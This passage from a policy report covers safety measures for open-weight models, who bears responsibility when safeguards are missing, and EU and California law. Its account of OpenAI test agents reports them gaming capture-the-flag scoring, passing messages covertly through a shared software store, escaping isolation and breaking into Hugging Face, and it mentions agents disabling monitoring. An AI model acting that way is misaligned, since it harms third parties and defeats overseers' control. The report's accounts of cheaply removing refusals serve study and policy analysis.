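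This defence gets weaker as open models improve. By August 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

A worst-case test also can't prove that nobody will do worse. OpenAI's researchers listed several things they might have missed, including better tools and larger collections of expert data. More generally, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering.

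### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If users can remove a model's refusals, its developer can try to keep the model from learning dangerous information in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents about areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter version of their filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed some of the suspicious documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

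The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of a weapons-related biology test, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models the researchers had protected after initial training.

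The filtered models were also much safer for ordinary deployers. They learned nothing dangerous when the researchers trained them further on general text unrelated to biology, whereas protections added after the initial training quickly stopped working under the same further training. A hospital that customises a filtered model is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use the missing information if it receives a document containing it, for instance from a search tool. Combining filtering with a protection added afterwards helped, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. They also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as being abusive or willing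 to comply with harmful requests. In other studies, models that had seen less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that resisting 300 million tokens of retraining isn't much protection in absolute terms, because anyone who can retrain a model a little can usually retrain it for longer. They expected the main obstacle to be finding suitable data. The relatively harmless test and training material they used had cost its makers more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

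Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, give a much lower estimate of the computing cost. They estimate that someone who already had the data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. They also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, with little effect on other proteins, and the difference grew with model size. But further training restored the lost ability, for about $80 of computing in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. When the missing data is easy to find, filtering protects against accidents much better than against a determined attacker.

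OpenAI tried a milder version on gpt-oss. Besides filtering out some hazardous material, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained without this reduction, and found no substantial difference in biology performance. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half as much text about a subject can still learn a lot about it.

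Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone. A developer couldn't sensibly remove facts about paracetamol overdoses, because nurses need them and a model without them couldn't warn a parent about an overdose. Filtering suits the few subjects on which a model should refuse everyone, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. The third position's use of context doesn't work with filtered knowledge, because a model can't tell even a trustworthy researcher something it never learned.

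A newer method could ease this problem. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models that store selected subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity, in separate modules. Removing a module has roughly the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted researchers on its own servers. Producing five combinations of abilities this way cost a fifth as much as training five filtered models. Amodei mentioned this line of research as a promising way to make open models safer, though Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown such methods only at small scale.

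### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to limit hacking ability in a far larger model, its new open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had deliberately trained it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed the security data from both stages for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

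Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
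| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3. Without the removal, the score would have been 57.2 percentage points higher than K3's, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

The timing may explain part of this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned before Moonshot removed anything, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the start. The subject probably matters too. A fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few documents, but much of what a hacker needs to know is also what a programmer needs to find and fix faults. Removing more would have risked the coding ability that makes the model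 useful.

### Training a model to resist later changes

Developers have also tried to train models to resist later changes, but this has worked poorly when they add the resistance at the end of training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that modest further training had consistently undone the existing methods. According to research that Tse and colleagues cite, some methods for making a model forget a subject hid the knowledge instead of removing it. Some tests have also made safeguards look more durable than they were.

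Starting earlier seems to work better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical documents from the training data, as in ordinary filtering, but at regular intervals during training they used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything.

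| Model with about 1 billion parameters | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, plus a method for forgetting applied afterwards | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering, plus suppression throughout training | 2.09 million tokens |

The advantage over filtering alone grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to more than 20 times in the largest, which is a good sign for bigger models. The loss of other knowledge was limited, although it was greater in biology than in unrelated subjects. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text, so the method multiplied a very small amount of retraining. The figures also can't be compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured recovery differently.

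### Careless deployers and deliberate attackers

These results separate two meanings of "standing alone". A model can behave well when a deployer forgets the filter and leaves the system prompt empty, yet be unable to withstand someone who sets out to change it. A deployer who customises the model for ordinary reasons falls somewhere between these two cases.

| What the developer puts into the weights | Nobody adds a filter | A deployer customises the model | Someone tries to undo the protection |
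|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Still works | May weaken unnoticed | Can almost disappear |
| Leaving material out | Still works, unless someone supplies the material | Held up well in tests | Costs more to undo, especially if data is scarce |
| Training to resist changes | Still works | Some methods fail quickly | Costs more to undo; no method is reliable yet |

Refusal training in open models is useful even if a skilled attacker can remove it, because most people who run a downloaded model have no wish to sabotage it. Critics who say the training inconveniences honest users for nothing tend to look only at the last column. The company behind the teenagers' app may download the official version, write a short prompt and never install Llama Guard. Its users then depend on the model's own training, which works as long as nobody weakens it. The previous section's figures for DeepSeek's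 R1 show how much can go wrong when a model has little such training and runs without its filter.

Developers can make the opposite mistake of presenting a high refusal rate as evidence that an open release is safe, although the rate applies only to the unmodified model.

Careless deployers and deliberate attackers both give developers reason not to let an open model rely on outside safeguards, but neither is a reason to make it refuse more ordinary questions. Extra refusals would do little to stop an attacker who can remove them, and might drive honest users to a modified copy that refuses nothing. An open model should give the same careful answer to the paracetamol question as any other model that can't count on outside safeguards.

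The developer has fewer options for truly dangerous subjects. It can leave the material out of the training data, withhold the weights, or show that the model can't do much harm even after someone has modified it. A licence or a law may make someone who modifies the model accountable, but it doesn't restore the refusals they removed.

### Added risk over tools already available

People who favour open release also reply that even a model an attacker can modify does little harm if it only gives the attacker what is already available elsewhere. They judge a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that of existing tools. Tse and colleagues write that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what people can already do cheaply.

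OpenAI used this argument for gpt-oss. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released version. After OpenAI's researchers modified gpt-oss, it was generally the most capable open model, but often by a small margin. They hadn't modified the other models in the same way, and the margin would probably have been smaller if they had. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

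Moonshot's cuts make the most sense in these terms. Constantin reports that the company didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. The cuts kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have overtaken. The reduction looks too small to make the model harmless, but on this test it was just large enough to keep Moonshot from giving attackers a better open tool than they already had.

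Moonshot's other comparison is less convincing because it leaves out the safeguards on closed models. According to Maier, the company defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. The fair comparison is with what an attacker can get from those models while their safeguards are running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model could complete 90 of 100 attacks but completes only 5 with its filters on. An open model that completes 81 is less capable, yet it lets the attacker complete 76 more attacks than the filtered model does.

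Like safeguard-reliant behaviour, the argument about added risk has the developer discount its own part in a harm because of something outside the model. The outside fact is firmer here, because nobody can withdraw a rival's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas a deployer might switch off a filter. The argument still doesn't excuse weak refusals, because an unrestricted model elsewhere makes no difference to a fourteen-year-old whose app runs a different one.

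Small additions can also accumulate. If each of ten releases scores 2 points higher than the best model before it, each developer can truthfully say that it added little, but attackers end up with a model that scores 20 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether a series of releases has changed what is acceptable.

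Open models are also catching up faster. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. This lag is the time defenders have to prepare for a new ability before anyone can download a model that has it.

A developer can give them a little more time by releasing in stages. Z.AI first let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, then widened access and offered an API. It published the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues cite this as a good example, though Z.AI helped write their guide. Until it published the weights, the company could still watch how people used the model, close an account or change a filter. It could also have withheld the weights if the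 partners had found something alarming.

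## Who is responsible when a safeguard is missing

When a safeguard is missing, someone has usually switched it off, forgotten it or assumed another company was running it. Licences, usage policies and laws are meant to settle in advance who is responsible for the result, but a hospital that is required to run a filter may still fail to do so.

### Contracts and default settings

Meta's *Developer use guide resources* says businesses that build on Llama "should deploy appropriate system level safeguards". Meta offers Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield, which looks for insecure code. A business that ignores this advice gets a model with no filter.

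The acceptable use policy in Llama's licence contains firmer rules. Meta forbids anyone to use Llama to operate critical infrastructure, whatever government certificates they hold, and gives the example of a company that wants help managing Burlington's electricity grid. A company that breaches this contractual duty can lose its licence. But the model would still run on the grid's computers, and Meta can't see what people do with a downloaded model, so it would probably learn of the breach only from a whistleblower or after a blackout.

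A technical guarantee doesn't depend on anyone having read the contract. Developers that host their own models can come closer to providing one because every request passes through their computers. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company's cybersecurity safeguards restrict clearly malicious work, such as writing ransomware, and some work that defenders do, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Security professionals can apply for access to certain models for legitimate work.

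Google left more to its deployers in 2025. Its programming interface for Gemini had adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. These filters were off by default for the Gemini 2.5 models. Deployers couldn't switch off the protections against content that endangers children.

| Developer and product | What it leaves to the deployer | What it can enforce | Filters on by default? |
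|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted models | The product's own rules and system prompt | Monitors use and can act against accounts | Some, on its production systems |
| Anthropic, hosted models | Guidance like that in the Claude apps' prompt | Blocks requests and vets security professionals | Yes, for several dangerous subjects |
| Google, Gemini interface in 2025 | The choice of filter settings | Can block requests | Only a few fixed protections |
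| Meta, downloaded Llama | A content policy, filters and monitoring | The licence, if it learns of a breach | No |
| DeepSeek, downloaded R1 | A risk control system | Almost nothing, since the MIT licence doesn't restrict use | No |

Even a filter that is on by default can fail. Anthropic, for example, had an 11-month gap in screening its contractors' chats. A contract is more reliable when someone checks that the other side is keeping it. Anthropic requires suppliers that store or process its data to undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certifications. A developer could ask its deployers for similar proof.

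### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a model on its developer, which the Act calls the provider. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from that duty. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful models, including open ones, must also test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

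"Deployer" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in this report. It covers an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hospital that buys a dosing tool. The company that built the tool on someone else's model is normally its provider. The Act's duties for deployers mostly concern systems it classes as high-risk, and take effect later than the rules for general-purpose models. Deployers of high-risk systems have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its performance. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties for it.

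According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a general-purpose model become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, that means more than 10²⁵. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so a team that does so and publishes the result would not become a provider under this test, however dangerous the change was. Even above the threshold, the modifier is responsible only for the modification.

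The original developer usually keeps its duties when another company builds the model into a product. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports an exception for developers that explicitly exclude distribution in the EU. Some developers might use this exception to pass the duties on, but the exclusion would have to be clear. Meta's terms for several Llama models that handle images deny rights to companies based in the EU but let companies based elsewhere sell products containing those models in the EU.

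A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta declined but must still meet the duties in the Act. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) explains that the signatories promised to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

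The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

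### California's frontier-AI law

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's plan covers hacking, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

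SB 53 requires developers to say what they will do and then do it, so an ambitious plan creates more duties than a vague one. It doesn't require a particular filter or monitor. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, but these are narrowly defined. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can count only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. A model that breaks into a company's systems and hurts nobody may therefore fall outside the reporting rule.

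### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a company while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

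OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, without internet access. However, they could install software from a shared internal store, and some of them discovered they could leave messages there by creating folders with long names. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, counts about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

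The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the program never checked transcripts for cheating, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

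The agents got in using flaws that Hugging Face didn't know about and login details that other people had accidentally left on the public internet. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

OpenAI already had many of the missing safeguards. It left the system prompts, filters and automatic reviews that protect its customers out of these tests because it wanted to find out what the models could do. It also wasn't running its monitors for reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, since the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

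Afterwards OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. Much of the model's good behaviour evidently depended on these protections, though OpenAI hadn't intended that. Some agents refused to join in even without them. One wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." after seeing what the others were doing to Hugging Face.

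People at OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet. When the agents' activity crashed the software store on 4 July, the leaders who handled the crash didn't know how significant the messages were. They had the store rebuilt, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. The agents soon built another board.

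METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and depended on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts. Their inquiry didn't cover the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, except where noted in its report.

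### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, failing to monitor its tests adequately and misleading the public about its safety practices. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

Bonta brought the case under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights a community shares. The state can therefore argue that OpenAI endangered or misled the public without having to show that the break-in was a reportable incident under SB 53.

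According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If true, this matters to anyone who relied on OpenAI's public account of its safeguards. But the two totals might count different kinds of events, and a company may investigate an incident before announcing it.

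California is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both entities, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count very differently, though. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which could cost much more.

OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who points to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. Other developers have had similar incidents, including four at Anthropic and one in which a Google model got into three companies' systems. These incidents make the problem look less like one company's carelessness,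 but they also make it harder to call the danger unforeseeable.

### Does the AI Act apply to a test?

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

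Some lawyers think these incidents fall outside the Commission's authority. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, extends this exemption to testing aimed at making a product. The main attacker among OpenAI's models was an internal research model that the company didn't plan to release, so on a plain reading it was exempt.

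The Commission told Soares that developers of advanced models must manage a model's risks throughout its life, starting with its main training run. *EU Commission* (2025), an August summary by the law firm Orrick, suggests how this might cover an internal model. Under the Commission's guidelines, anything the original developer builds from the same main training run counts as the same model. If OpenAI's research model shared its training run with a model already on sale, the Commission could argue that the exemption had ended. Its argument could be simpler for any model already on the market when OpenAI tested it.

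Two other arguments for applying the Act look less promising. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company uses a model internally, even if it never sells the model. But OpenAI was testing these agents, and Apollo accepts that testing before any such use is probably exempt. The second argument is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act's rules on such testing seem to be about planned trials, and nobody at OpenAI planned to test anything on Hugging Face.

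The Commission apparently believes that at least some duties apply during testing. Soares reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape in May involving the software library RubyGems. Even if the Commission wins the argument, it might not gain much control. It can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but this does little about a model that was never for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher Soares interviewed, adds that a company can shut one model down and carry on with another. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out what they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

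Exempt research still has to comply with other EU law. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer may be able to argue that it didn't want a product to leave its control. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher, asked in the same article whether a developer should be able to defend itself by saying it didn't want the harm, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

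### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

Gori's question leads to the principle, common in the law and economics of accidents, that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Making someone else responsible wastes money, because they will spend more to achieve the same safety or fail to achieve it.

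Suppose a hospital switches off a filter because it slows down the dosing tool, and a nurse then gets a wrong answer that the filter would have caught. Under the principle, the hospital is clearly responsible, because it could have prevented this by leaving the filter on and accepting a short delay, while the developer would have had to retrain its model.

The answer can change when many deployers make the same mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that running the filter costs each deployer $2,000 over the life of a model, and training the model to manage without it costs the developer $500,000. For one hospital, the filter is far cheaper. But if 1,000 deployers are likely to switch it off, their filters would cost $2 million in total, four times as much as the training. The developer can then prevent the harm most cheaply, provided the training works and doesn't make the model refuse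 too many honest questions. Those refusals count against the training even though they don't appear in the developer's accounts.

The developer could leave the filter on by default and show deployers what it prevents before they switch it off. This may take even less work, and deployers who don't need the filter can still turn it off.

Now suppose the developer never mentioned that its model needed a filter. It could have warned deployers in a few sentences, while each deployer would have had to test the model to discover the problem. The developer could therefore have prevented the harm most easily. Installing a filter would have been cheaper for the deployer than retraining the model would have been for the developer, but the deployer had no reason to buy a filter it didn't know it needed.

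### Who knew?

A second principle puts responsibility on whoever knows which safeguards exist. The hospital that switched off its filter is again responsible, because it knew the filter was off. If it was running the model on its own computers, the developer had no way to find out.

The principle is harder to apply to a developer that gave no warning, because the deployer knows there is no filter, but the developer is the one that knows, or should know, how the model behaves without one. DeepSeek published its figures for R1 without a filter and advised deployers to add one. A deployer that ignores this advice has little excuse. If DeepSeek had kept the figures to itself, it would bear much more of the responsibility, since it could have shared them with almost no effort.

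A developer might label a switch "faster responses" without explaining that it turns off a safety check. A hospital that uses the switch would then not know that the check is off. The developer should bear much of the responsibility, though a hospital that skipped its own tests would still deserve some.

Taken literally, this principle rewards ignorance. A developer that never tests its model without a filter can truthfully say it didn't know the model needed one. The law can deal with this by judging a company on what it could have found out at a reasonable cost, as the AI Act's testing duties do for the most powerful models. Punishing companies for what they know can also discourage them from looking. METR's investigators wrote that they were aware of this risk at OpenAI, because a harsh report might make other companies reluctant to invite outsiders in. Bonta's complaint draws on problems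 OpenAI itself had reported, including agents that disabled monitoring.

In the Hugging Face case, both principles point to OpenAI. It had already built the monitors, so running them would mainly have required computing power, and it alone knew which protections it had left off. One of its teams had also seen the early signs. Hugging Face could have fixed the flaws in its software, but it didn't know about them or about the test. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the laws in California's complaint, because a company can be best placed to prevent a harm without having a legal duty to do so.

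### Why the law doesn't settle how a model should act

A model can't tell from a hospital's legal duty to check every paracetamol dose whether anyone is checking tonight. If nobody is and the model gets a dose wrong, the patient's family may receive compensation, but the patient's liver will still be damaged. Regular inspections, and fines for missed checks, would give the model better reason to expect a pharmacist to be checking.

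Treating a rule as evidence would be even more dangerous with Burlington's electricity grid. A Llama model controlling the grid might reason that Meta's terms forbid such use, so the grid must be simulated. That would be a terrible reason to operate it carelessly.

Legal risk is also a poor guide to how cautious a model should be. A family may sue over a wrong dose, but a parent who gets no answer about a feverish child is much less likely to sue. A developer that trained its model only to avoid lawsuits would therefore probably make it refuse too much. If the law put all the responsibility on deployers, the developer might instead release a careless model with a long list of recommended filters.

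Courts and regulators may take years to decide whether the AI Act covered OpenAI's tests. Whatever they decide, an agent that comes across a real company's passwords in the meantime should leave them alone.
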